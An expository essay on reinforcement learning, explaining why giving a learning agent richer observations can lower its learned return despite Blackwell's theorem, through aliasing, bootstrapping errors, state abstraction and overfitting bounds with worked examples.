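# When giving a learning agent richer observations degrades its policy

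## Why more information should not hurt, and what that assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, either a program or a robot controlled by one, learns by trial and error how to act. Its designers decide how much information it receives about its surroundings at each moment. They might give it one camera or three, the latest picture or the last hundred, a summary of a web page or the whole page. In theory, extra information should not hurt an agent that already makes the best possible use of what it observes, because it can disregard whatever it does not need. That theory is old and correct, but an agent that is still learning does not use its observations that well. In practice, engineers who add sensors, lengthen an agent's memory or widen its view sometimes end up with a worse agent.

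### The loop of state, observation, action and reward

The standard model of such an agent is a loop. The environment is in some *state*, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an *observation*, which may leave out parts of the state or include much that isn't in it, and chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and the environment moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. The *return* is the total reward over one run of the task, called an episode. Later rewards often count for less, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, and learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return.

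If the observation is the state itself, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward for each such step, and γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions.

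Most agents observe less than the full state. A robot's camera doesn't show what is behind the robot, and a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the MDP to these cases by adding a set of possible observations and the probability O(s, ω) that state s produces observation ω. As Krishnamurthy (2015) notes in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, a POMDP whose observations are noiseless and equal to the state is an MDP.

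The designer of an agent for a POMDP must choose what the policy takes as input. The simplest policies use only the latest observation, but *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) warns that these are often too poor to capture how the system behaves. A policy can instead use a history, the sequence of past observations, actions and rewards. Given the full history and a correct model of the environment, Bayes' rule yields a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given that history. An optimal policy needs only the belief state as input, but computing such a policy is intractable for POMDPs in general.

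### The argument that more cannot hurt

Designers can make an agent's observations richer by adding a sensor, raising the level of detail, letting the agent keep more of its history, or widening its view of the environment. In each case, anyone with the richer observation can produce the poorer one from it, by ignoring the new sensor, blurring the picture, forgetting the older frames or cropping the view. The theory needs "richer" to have this meaning. Swapping a camera for a microphone makes observations different but not richer in this sense, so the theory does not predict whether the agent gains.

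An agent with the richer observation can compute the poorer one, so it can follow any policy based on the poorer observation, taking the same actions in the same situations and earning the same return. The *achievable value* of a set of observations is the return of the best policy that uses them. Achievable value therefore never falls when observations become richer.

The argument survives if chance enters the computation. An agent with a sharp thermometer can imitate one with a noisy thermometer by adding noise to its own readings. In the notation of Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, let f(x | θ) be the probability that the better source gives signal x when the truth is θ, and g(y | θ) the same for the worse source. The better source can imitate the worse one if there is a recipe γ(y | x), with no access to θ, such that

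g(y | θ) = Σₓ γ(y | x) f(x | θ) for every y and θ.

This γ is not the discount factor. The agent receives x, draws a fictitious y from the recipe, and acts on y.

The statistician David Blackwell turned this into a theorem. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a statistician can achieve with the first every profile of expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that an experiment that can imitate another is more informative, but he could prove the converse only when there are two candidate truths. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction and gave a new proof of a result that Sherman and Stein had reached for experiments with finitely many outcomes. The less obvious converse implies that if one experiment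 cannot imitate another, it does worse in at least one decision problem.

Blackwell's setting has a single decision, whereas an agent makes many, and its actions affect the states it reaches next. Krishnamurthy states the corresponding result for POMDPs, which is that if a better sensor's readings can be used to simulate a poorer sensor's, the optimal cumulative cost with the better sensor is never higher. The agent can run this simulation at every step. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the simulated run has the same probabilities as a real run with the poorer sensor.

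Which of two information sources is richer can depend on when the information arrives. Renou and Venel consider two equally weighted decisions about a fixed unknown fact. One source reveals nothing before the first decision and everything before the second. The other gives a hint before the first decision that is right 7 times in 12, and nothing afterwards. They show that the late, complete source is better in every such problem. This ranking depends on the hint being weak. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess between two equally likely answers, the late source averages 0.75 per decision, so an early hint that is right 80% of the time would do better. Tasks that punish errors heavily could still favor the late source, and then neither source would be richer than the other.

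I. J. Good reached the same conclusion for a single decision-maker in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less evidence is just as correct. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, discusses Good's answer, a three-page note from 1967, and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics. Good's proof needs one inequality. Let g(k, j) be the expected utility of act j given that an observation turns out as k, multiplied by the probability of k. An agent that decides without looking must choose one act for all outcomes, and gets maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). An agent that looks first can choose a separate act for each outcome, and gets Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The second quantity cannot be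 smaller, because the agent that looks can still choose the same act every time. The two are equal only when a single act is best whatever the observation shows.

For example, suppose a robot must deliver a parcel through door A or door B, and the addressee is behind A in 60% of cases. Without further information, the robot should always choose A, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If a sign points to the correct door 80% of the time, the robot should follow it, and it succeeds 80% of the time. If the sign is right only 55% of the time, the robot should choose A even when the sign points to B, because the addressee is then still more often behind A (27% of all cases) than behind B (22%). The robot still succeeds 60% of the time. Such a sign is a distractor, an input that the best policy can ignore without loss.

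### What the argument takes for granted

Good's short proof rests on unstated conditions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must be free and must not disturb the thing observed. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then pick the best act. Skyrms illustrates failures of these conditions with a prisoner who expects a mindworm to corrupt his reasoning and a compulsive loser who reasons well but picks the worst option. Learning agents often draw the wrong lesson from what they observe, even without a mindworm.

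The condition that looking changes nothing can fail for software agents too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents small puzzles in which a language-model agent may read records and then travel back in time to change one fact, but anything it has read must stay true. In 30 of the puzzles, one record is a trap. The best policy leaves it unread and succeeds 90% of the time on average, while a policy that reads it first and plays perfectly afterwards succeeds 41% of the time. Ignoring the information does not help, because reading the record already prevents the agent from changing that fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap in 56% of episodes and succeeded in 67%; DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% and stayed close to the optimum. The puzzles are artificial, but reading can have side effects elsewhere too, as when opening a message sends a read receipt. The theorems cover such cases only if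 the decision model represents reading as an action with consequences.

For an agent that learns, six more assumptions matter, and learning can break every one of them:

- The agent finds the best policy. A learner improves its policy step by step and stops wherever the search stops, and a richer observation can make the search harder.
- Data and computation are unlimited. With finite experience, a learner meets each distinct observation less often as observations grow more detailed, and some of the regularities it picks up are accidents.
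- Use resembles training. An added input may go along with the right action in training and come apart from it later, as when a driving policy that learned from human drivers brakes because the brake light on the dashboard is on.
- The training signal is the return itself. Many learners optimize a substitute, such as agreement with an expert's recorded actions or their own estimate of future reward, and an input that improves the substitute can lower the return.
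- The information is still there in use. Simulators can supply exact positions and speeds that no real sensor delivers, and a policy that relies on them fails once they are gone.
- Other agents do not react. Opponents or partners may behave differently because of what the agent can see, and even perfect reasoners can then lose by a public announcement: Zhang cites Hirshleifer's 1971 result that traders can be worse off if they learn an outcome before they trade.

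The imitation step also requires computation that the theorem leaves out. A camera image may contain everything in a hand-made list of object positions, so in principle the image is the richer observation. To use the old policy, though, the agent must first extract the positions from the pixels. A learning agent must work out how to do this from the same limited experience that also teaches it how to act.

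### Achievable value and learned value

Achievable value is a property of the task and the observations. What an engineer measures is *learned value*, the return of the policy that a particular learner reaches with a given amount of data. The two differ by whatever the learner loses on the way:

learned value = achievable value − losses from learning.

Richer observations never lower the achievable value, but they can raise or lower the losses from learning. Performance drops exactly when those losses grow by more than the achievable value does. An experiment in which an extra sensor makes a robot perform worse therefore doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, but the theorem is also poor evidence that the sensor will help.

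The unreliable sign at the two doors shows how this happens. Suppose a learner has ten recorded deliveries. In the five where the sign pointed to A, the addressee was behind A four times. In the five where it pointed to B, the addressee was behind B three times. A learner that cannot see the sign pools the ten cases, finds A ahead by six to four, and always chooses A from then on. It succeeds 60% of the time. A learner that sees the sign treats the two groups separately, learns to follow the sign, and succeeds 55% of the time. The achievable value is 60% for both. Such a sample is not unusual. In five deliveries with the sign pointing to B, door B comes out ahead about 40% of the time, even though A is still the better choice. More data would correct the mistake, which is why François-Lavet and colleagues distinguish an overfitting error that vanishes with more data from a bias that does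 not.

Some performance losses persist however much data the learner gets. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, found one in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent must hold a quantity near zero while a second quantity, which it never observes, keeps pushing the first around. The best policy that uses only the current observation has a control cost 10.4% higher than the ideal controller, which keeps a running estimate of the hidden quantity. This modest gap is due to the poorer input. A standard learning method's average update settles at a policy whose control cost is 35% higher than that of the best policy available to it, and which pushes back against each deviation fifteen times as hard.

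The problem is the substitute objective that the method optimizes. The learner's critic estimates future cost from the current observation. The hidden quantity keeps restoring the motion that the control removes, so deviations seem to persist. The critic has no term for a hidden cause, so its estimate ties the persistence to the deviations themselves. At the best policy, it estimates that cost curves upward with a coefficient of 16.7, when the true value is 1.11, and the part that chooses actions then pushes harder. Gözel started six runs at the best policy, and all six drifted away from it, though there is no proof that such runs reach the predicted resting point.

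In this problem, richer input would have helped learning as well as control, because learning with a critic that sees the full state comes to rest at the best policy. In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, another kind of richer input, a memory of past observations, did not fix the learning, although it expands what the policy can represent. Having the learner count actual costs over more steps before relying on its own estimates did fix it.

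## Aliasing: when different situations look the same

Poor observations can lower the best return an agent could reach, and they can also make the agent learn badly, as in Gözel's control problem. Richer observations never lower the best reachable return, but they can make learning worse, depending on which situations they let the agent distinguish.

### The price of not telling states apart

*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) describes a robot that can only see forward and must decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way. States like these, which require different actions but produce the same observation, are *aliased*.

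*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a two-state task that shows how much aliasing can reduce an agent's return. The right action is A in state 1 and B in state 2. It earns +1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that observes the state always chooses the right action and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

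Now suppose that both states produce the same observation and that the policy uses only the current observation. A deterministic policy must then choose the same action forever. At best, its first action is right but moves the agent to the state where that action is wrong, so it earns 1 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −8. Tossing a coin at every step earns 0 on average. In an MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomness never helps, but here it raises the return by 8. The rewards in the original example are +R and −R, and the loss grows in proportion to R, so failing to distinguish two states can lower the return by an arbitrarily large amount.

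An agent that remembers its last action can do much better without a new sensor by alternating between A and B. If its first action is wrong, it stays in place and the other action is right next time. If its first action is right, it moves to the state where the other action is right. The agent is therefore wrong on the first step at most, and earns at least −1 + 9 = 8. The benefit of a new sensor depends on how much the agent can already infer. A sensor that distinguishes the two states would raise the achievable value from 0 to 10 for an agent without memory, but by at most 2 points for an agent with one step of memory.

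### Learning one estimate from another

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate *values*, the returns to expect from a state or an action. A learner can estimate a value by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the rewards. A quicker way, called *bootstrapping*, is to update one estimate from another. After a single step, the learner adds the reward it received to the discounted current estimate for what came next, and moves its old estimate toward that sum. Q-learning, a widely used method, does this for every state-action pair.

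Bootstrapping works in an MDP because the next state contains everything that matters for the future. An observation that covers several states lacks some of this information, so its value estimate is an average over those states. Bootstrapping passes this average back to the preceding state, even if that state can lead to only one of the states in the average.

Singh and colleagues worked out where Q-learning ends up when observations take the place of states and the learner explores according to a fixed random rule. The learned value of action a at observation o satisfies

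Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₒ′ P(o′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) ],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and P(s | o, a) is the fraction of the time that the true state was s when the learner observed o and took action a. That fraction depends on how the learner explores. In an MDP the way of exploring makes no difference to the final values, provided that the learner keeps trying everything.

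Suppose the learner in the two-state task explores by choosing A 90% of the time. Action A moves it from state 1 to state 2 and then keeps it there, so it spends 90% of its time in state 2, where B is right. Over this experience B earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step, and the equation gives it a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. But a policy that always chooses B earns −8 at best. B looked good only because the learner seldom chose it. If the learner explored mostly with B, A would look good instead.

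Bootstrapping can fail even when aliasing doesn't make the best policy any worse. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) describes a row of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal to the right of state 6. The agent can move left or right, and the only reward is 5,000 for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.8, the true values under the best policy are 2,048 in state 2, 2,560 in state 3, 3,200 in state 4, 4,000 in state 5 and 5,000 in state 6. The learner can identify every state except 2 and 5, which it can't tell apart. Whitehead and Ballard call any such overlap perceptual aliasing. Moving right is the best action in both states, so the agent can still follow the optimal policy.

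Suppose the learner starts with that policy and bootstraps after every step. On each run, it meets the ambiguous observation just before state 3 and again just before state 6, so its estimate M for that observation settles at 0.8 times the average of its estimates for those two states. State 4 comes one step before the ambiguous observation and state 3 comes two steps before it, so their estimates are 0.8M and 0.64M. State 6's estimate is 5,000, so M = 0.8 × (0.64M + 5,000)/2, which gives about 2,688 for the ambiguous observation and about 2,150 for state 4. Moving left from state 3 leads to the ambiguous observation and moving right leads to state 4, so left now seems better and the learner turns back. Moving left from state 3 always leads to state 2, never state 5, but the learner has only one estimate for both states.

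Whitehead and Ballard found that the policy then never settles. Once the learner turns back, it seldom reaches state 5, so its estimate for the ambiguous observation falls and the false peak vanishes. The learner then heads right again, which brings the peak back.

If the learner averaged complete returns instead, it would value the ambiguous observation at 3,024 and state 4 at 3,200, so it would keep going right. Singh and colleagues note that in tasks that end at a goal, averaging complete returns gives each observation its correct average value. There is some evidence that this helps in practice. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning often does poorly when the agent does not observe the full state, while Loch and Singh showed that methods such as Sarsa(λ), which give more weight to the total reward, often do very well.

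However, correct averages don't make the search for a policy easy. The same work cites Littman's proof that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. An MDP has a policy that is best from every state, but Singh and colleagues also construct aliased tasks in which any policy change that raises the value of one observation lowers the value of another.

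### A case with an exact solution

Gözel's control problem shows the exact size of the bootstrapping error. The agent observes a quantity v, which a hidden quantity keeps disturbing, and applies a control of −k times v, where k is the gain. The cost is the square of v plus the square of the control. The best gain, 1.649, has a cost of 0.2196, compared with 0.1989 for the ideal controller. But the learner's average update is zero at a gain of 24.79.

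Once the system has settled, the average of v² is the same at every observation. Let m be this average and c the average of v times the next v. The balance between the control and the hidden push makes c almost equal to m.

The critic represents future cost as a constant plus a multiple of v². With bootstrapping after one step, this multiple settles at

h(1 + k²)m² / (m² − γc²),

where h is the time between observations. Because c is close to m and γ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero and the multiple is far too large. At the best gain it is 16.7. The true multiple is about (1 + k²)/(2k + ρ) = 1.11, where ρ is the discount rate per unit of time.

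The actor, which sets the gain, raises it for as long as the critic's predicted savings exceed the cost of the extra control. A higher gain also raises the critic's multiple, and if the agent observed and acted continuously, the savings and the cost would never balance. With an interval of 0.05 between observations, they balance at a gain of 24.79, and halving the interval roughly doubles that gain. The cost levels off near 0.300, the cost of canceling the hidden push, because that is all the control does at a high gain.

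A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how long the learner counts actual costs before it relies on the critic's estimate. At 0 the learner counts one step, and near 1 it counts almost all of them. Gözel calculated where the average update comes to rest:

| λ | Resting gain | Cost | Excess over the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.79 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 20.55 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 8.61 | 0.2699 | 23% |
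| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99, although many practitioners consider 0.95 cautious. As a rule of thumb, the learner must look ahead about two to three times as long as the hidden push lasts, so no value of λ is safe for every problem. At λ = 0.97, the excess cost is 29.6% in the standard problem but only 3.9% if the push fades twice as fast.

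Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem with proximal policy optimization, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Some networks received only the current v, and others received the last 32 values, which contain the information needed to estimate the hidden push. Each setting had five runs of ten million steps. The longer input makes a lower cost achievable, but the networks that received it did only slightly better. Their median cost was 0.3165 at λ = 0.9 and 0.2265 at λ = 0.99, compared with 0.3175 and 0.2338 for networks that received only the current v. No run beat 0.2196, the cost of the best policy without memory.

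The result for λ is better supported than the result for memory. However, the formulas describe the average update, and the six runs that started at the best gain had climbed only to 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. The resting gain also depends on the statistics of the hidden push. It ranged from 8.75 to 29.88 across five kinds of push with the same strength and persistence, although the cost changed little. The memory result comes from one family of tasks and one implementation of one algorithm. In an earlier implementation by Gözel, networks that received past values did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9, and Gözel has not isolated the reason for the difference. Recurrent networks, which learn what to remember, have not been tested on this problem.

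### Separating only some of the states

A sensor that reveals the whole state removes all of these errors, but most sensors reveal only part of it. Whitehead and Ballard's row of states shows that improving a sensor can make learning worse if the sensor still reveals only part of the state.

A blind learner, for which all seven states look the same, has only two values to estimate, one for left and one for right. Moving right sometimes reaches the goal and moving left never does, so Q-learning assigns right the higher value and the learner always moves right, which is optimal. A sensor that identifies every state except 2 and 5 gives the learner strictly richer observations, but the learner then turns back at state 3. Adding a sensor that distinguishes states 2 and 5 makes the task an MDP, and Q-learning finds the optimal policy again. The achievable value is the same in all three cases,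 so the loss with the partial sensor comes entirely from learning. Whitehead and Ballard did not compare their learner with a blind one, but the result follows from their task and the Q-learning rule. The partial sensor does harm because it lets the learner behave differently in state 3, where its estimates are misleading.

McCallum's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, similarly describes a maze in which the distinctions that are enough to represent the optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

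Agents often fail to use an option to gather more information. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) trained agents on a grid of four cells. Before each move, the agent doesn't know which cell it is in, but it can ask questions such as whether it is in the left half. It loses the answer after the move. With a suitable reward for asking, the best policy is to ask that one question, then move right if the answer is yes and down if it is no. They tested six algorithms on 100 versions of the task, with 100 runs of each. The most common outcome was a policy that asks nothing and always makes the same move.

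In a second experiment, Kohler and colleagues tried many settings of each algorithm. Q-learning found the best policy in only 3% of runs, compared with 50% when it observed the full state. The same algorithms consistently solved a version in which the agent's moves have no effect on which state comes next, which makes the problem equivalent to an ordinary MDP. This suggests that aliasing, rather than the questions themselves, was the main cause of the failures.

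There is little evidence that partial separation does harm. None of these works takes a fixed task, adds a sensor that separates some of the aliased states, and measures a drop in performance. The row-of-states example proves that such a drop is possible, but not that it is common. In the experiments by Gözel and by Kohler and colleagues, the extra information mostly went unused and did little harm.

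### Choosing which states to separate

McCallum's thesis points out that an agent can have too many distinctions and too few at the same time. Its sensors may report many irrelevant details and still miss a fact it needs to choose the right action. Several researchers have therefore built agents that learn which distinctions to make.

Whitehead and Ballard's learner handles aliasing by changing what it looks at. The learner is a simulated robot that moves blocks and has two markers, each of which reports the features of one block. Moving a marker gives the robot a different view of the same scene, and only some of these views are ambiguous. In a deterministic world, the estimated return for an ambiguous view will sooner or later exceed the return the robot gets. The algorithm then resets that estimate to zero, so the robot relies on the unambiguous views.

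The robot had 30 steps to pick up a green block from a pile of four. At first it failed almost every time. After 1,000 trials it failed less than 5% of the time and needed just under 12 steps on average, about 25% more than the optimal number. The method depends on a predictable world. If chance affects the outcome, the value estimates for reliable views will sometimes be too high, and the algorithm will discard those views too.

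McCallum's algorithms use statistics instead, so they can handle chance. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes an algorithm that starts with few internal states and splits one only when this helps to predict the return. It groups the agent's experiences in a state by what came just before, computes a confidence interval for the return that followed in each group, and splits the state if the intervals don't overlap.

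*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes a later version, U-Tree, which can also ignore individual parts of an observation. It learned to weave through simulated highway traffic by choosing where to look and when to change lanes. The sensors could deliver more than 2,500 different readings, and some situations required a memory of three steps. A learner that always kept the last three readings would need to distinguish more than 15 billion cases. U-Tree needed 143 internal states, and it drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

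Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, split an observation only if doing so should lead to a better policy. Their algorithm is meant to help a human designer decide, for example, whether a tutoring program needs a webcam to detect frustration. For each observation, it infers how the recorded experience might divide into two hidden cases, relabels the records accordingly, and estimates how well the best policy could do with the split. It proposes the split if the gain in value, multiplied by a measure of how much the policy changes, passes a threshold. In a small maze with a simulated designer, it split one ambiguous observation in two and found the optimal policy in fewer episodes than a strong earlier method.

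The two criteria give different results for states 2 and 5 in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states. A test for better predictions would separate them because they lead to different returns, but a test for a better policy would not, because they call for the same action. Keramati and Brunskill's algorithm can leave them together because it evaluates a policy by replaying sequences of recorded experience and uses averages of complete returns where the records run out. A learner that bootstraps from one observation to the next may need to separate two states even though it should do the same thing in both.

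## How the data needed grows with what the agent can tell apart

A learner that treats two states as one can use its experience in either to judge its actions in both. If it separates them, it must judge each from a smaller share of the same experience, so it needs more data. The separation may be worth the extra data if the two states call for different actions, but otherwise the learner usually gains nothing from it.

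### The cost of useless distinctions

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, regardless of the circumstances. The learner tries each action 64 times, then sticks to the one that was rewarded more often, tossing a coin if they tied. It settles on A in 98.9% of runs, so its expected reward per choice is then 0.598, just short of the best possible 0.6.

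Now suppose a sensor adds k bits to each observation that are unrelated to the payoffs but distinguish 2^k contexts. If the learner keeps separate records for each context and the data split evenly, it has only n = 64/2^k tries of each action per context. A success of A and a failure of B each have probability 0.6 and count in A's favor, so the 2n tries in a context work like 2n votes that are each right 60% of the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, the learner picks A with probability P, the chance that the majority of 2n − 1 such votes is right. Its expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.2P.

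| Useless bits k | Tries of each action per context | Chance of picking A | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.989 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.872 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.787 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.710 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.530 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.520 |

The achievable value is 0.6 in every row. An agent that chooses at random earns 0.5, so six useless bits remove about four-fifths of the learner's gain from its 128 tries. To get back to 0.598, the learner would need 64 tries of each action in each of the 64 contexts, or 4,096 tries of each action. Every further bit doubles that number.

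A learner needs the most data when it keeps separate records for every context. It needs less when it generalizes from one context to another, and for some tasks there are algorithms whose data needs depend on the number of underlying states rather than the number of possible observations.

### Which states an agent can safely merge

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state. The agent learns and acts using only the abstract state, so it cannot distinguish states that φ merges. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's position across the hallway does not affect the best action or the return, so φ can drop it and keep only the distance along the hallway.

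Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted abstractions into five types according to what the merged states must have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate what each type guarantees for planning, which computes a policy from a known model, and for Q-learning:

| What merged states must share | Is the policy planned on abstract states optimal? | Q-learning on abstract states |
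|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probabilities of reaching each abstract state | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yields an optimal policy, but its estimates may never settle unless it explores by a fixed rule |
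| The best action only | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

Each condition in the table implies the one below it, so an agent can merge more states under the lower conditions. In an example by Walsh and colleagues, the state has two coordinates, a color and a counter, each with d possible values. An agent that must preserve the optimal action values can drop the counter. If it needs to preserve only the best action and its value, it can also drop the color, and the number of abstract states no longer depends on d. Preserving only the best action also lets it drop one of the coordinates, but planning on what remains gives a suboptimal policy.

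An agent can go wrong by merging states even when it should do the same thing in all of them. Whitehead and Ballard's learner went wrong this way when it gave states 2 and 5 a single estimate. Merging all seven of their states also preserves the best action but does no harm, so merging of the last type in the table may or may not cause harm.

Exact matches are rare in practice, but Abel lists a bound on the loss in return from approximate ones. If the optimal action values within each group differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2εR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward.

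### Bias and overfitting

The types in the table describe what a learner can achieve with unlimited data, while the payoff example is about limited data. François-Lavet and colleagues consider both cases for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs in a POMDP. Their φ maps histories, not states, to abstract states. The learner counts how often each abstract state followed another, treats the counts as an MDP and computes the best policy for it.

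Let V* be the return of the best policy that uses the full history. Let V_D be the return of the policy computed from a dataset D, and V_∞ the return of the policy that the same procedure would produce from unlimited data. Then

V* − E[V_D] = (V* − V_∞) + (V_∞ − E[V_D]),

where E is the average over datasets. The first bracket is the asymptotic bias and the second is the overfitting error.

Their bound on the bias is

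V* − V_∞ ≤ 2εR_max / (1 − γ)³.

Here ε bounds how much φ loses about the hidden state. For every history, the belief state given the full history and the belief state given only φ's summary must differ by at most ε, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the summary loses nothing about the hidden state, ε is 0 and so is the bias.

Their bound on the overfitting error holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

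V_∞ − V_D ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √( (1/2n) × ln( 2|φ| |A|^(1+|φ|) / δ ) ).

|φ| is the number of histories that the agent can tell apart, |A| is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the dataset contains each action after each distinguishable history.

Increasing the number of distinguishable histories, |φ|, raises this bound in two ways. First, a policy picks one of |A| actions for each history, so there are |A|^|φ| policies. With more policies, it is more likely that one looks good by accident, and the logarithm of their number grows in proportion to |φ|. Second, the data are spread more thinly. If N recorded steps divide evenly among the history-action pairs, each pair gets n = N/(|φ||A|) steps. For large |φ|, the bound therefore grows roughly in proportion to |φ|/√N, so keeping it constant while doubling the number of histories the agent distinguishes takes four times the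 data.

François-Lavet and colleagues conclude that an extra feature helps only if it improves the agent's knowledge of the hidden state enough to outweigh the added risk of overfitting. This is a good rule of thumb, but richer observations can also increase the bias, as the partial sensor does in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states.

### The best history length rises with the data

To test the trade-off, François-Lavet and colleagues generated 50 random POMDPs, each with five hidden states, two actions and five possible observations. In each state, the matching observation appears half the time. For each POMDP, they recorded 20 datasets of each size, ranging from 2 to 5,000 runs. Each run lasted 100 steps, with random actions. The learner's input was the current observation alone (h = 1), or the current observation plus the last one (h = 2) or two (h = 3) observation-action pairs. They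 tested each learned policy on 1,000 fresh runs.

With only a few recorded runs, the shortest history earned the highest return on average. As the datasets grew, the best history length rose from 1 to 2 and then to 3, and returns varied less between datasets. This variation can be large when data are scarce. In one POMDP, 50 policies were trained with h = 2, each on a different set of five runs. Their returns ranged from 28 to 42, with a median of 33, although only the training data differed.

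In a repeat of the experiment, a neural network replaced the table of counts. The network lost less than the table when data were scarce and did as well when they were plentiful, but longer histories still made it overfit more than short ones.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task, running the power supply of a house with solar panels, a battery and hydrogen storage. Every hour the agent decides whether to make hydrogen, burn it or leave it alone. Its input includes recent consumption and solar production, which carry information about the time of day, the weather and the season. The production data came from a house in Belgium. Scarcity was simulated by replacing parts of each season with copies of other parts, which cut the variety of the data by a factor of up to 16. Longer histories led to better policies than shorter ones with the full data, but to worse policies when variety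 was low.

### Why the bounds cannot choose an input

The bounds predict the right direction in these experiments, but they are too loose to use for choosing a history length, as François-Lavet and colleagues acknowledge. They trained with a discount factor of 0.95, so the discounted return cannot exceed 20R_max, and a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below that.

The agent distinguishes 5 histories with h = 1, 50 with h = 2 and 500 with h = 3, because each extra step multiplies the number by five observations and two actions. At δ = 0.05, the overfitting bound drops below 20R_max only when the dataset contains each action after each history about 7,600 times for h = 1, 34,000 times for h = 2 and 286,000 times for h = 3. The largest datasets in the experiment had 500,000 steps, or about 500 per history and action at h = 3, and by that size the longest history was already the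 best choice.

The bias bound is no better. At γ = 0.95 it equals 16,000εR_max, so it is informative only if ε is below 0.00125, which requires the summary to preserve the belief state almost perfectly. The learner also cannot calculate ε without knowing the true POMDP.

The overfitting bound is loose even for the two actions that pay 0.6 and 0.4, where there is only one decision and no discounting. The learner can lose at most 0.2, but the bound is 0.40 with no useless bits and 5.5 with five. The average loss is 0.002 with no useless bits and 0.070 with five.

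### When a new sensor is worth its data

Suppose one of the five bits in the payoff example does affect the payoffs. When it is 1, action A yields a payoff with probability 0.6 + d and B with 0.4 − d. When it is 0, the probabilities are 0.6 − d for A and 0.4 + d for B. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, so a learner without the sensor earns about 0.60 as before. If d is below 0.1, A is better either way and the achievable value stays at 0.6. If d is above 0.1, B is better when the bit is 0, and the achievable value with the sensor is 0.5 + d.

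A learner with the sensor that keeps separate records for all 32 contexts can expect these payoffs:

| Effect d | Achievable value with the sensor | Learned value, 64 tries of each action | Learned value, 256 tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.557 | 0.590 |
| 0.15 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.628 |
| 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.634 | 0.677 |

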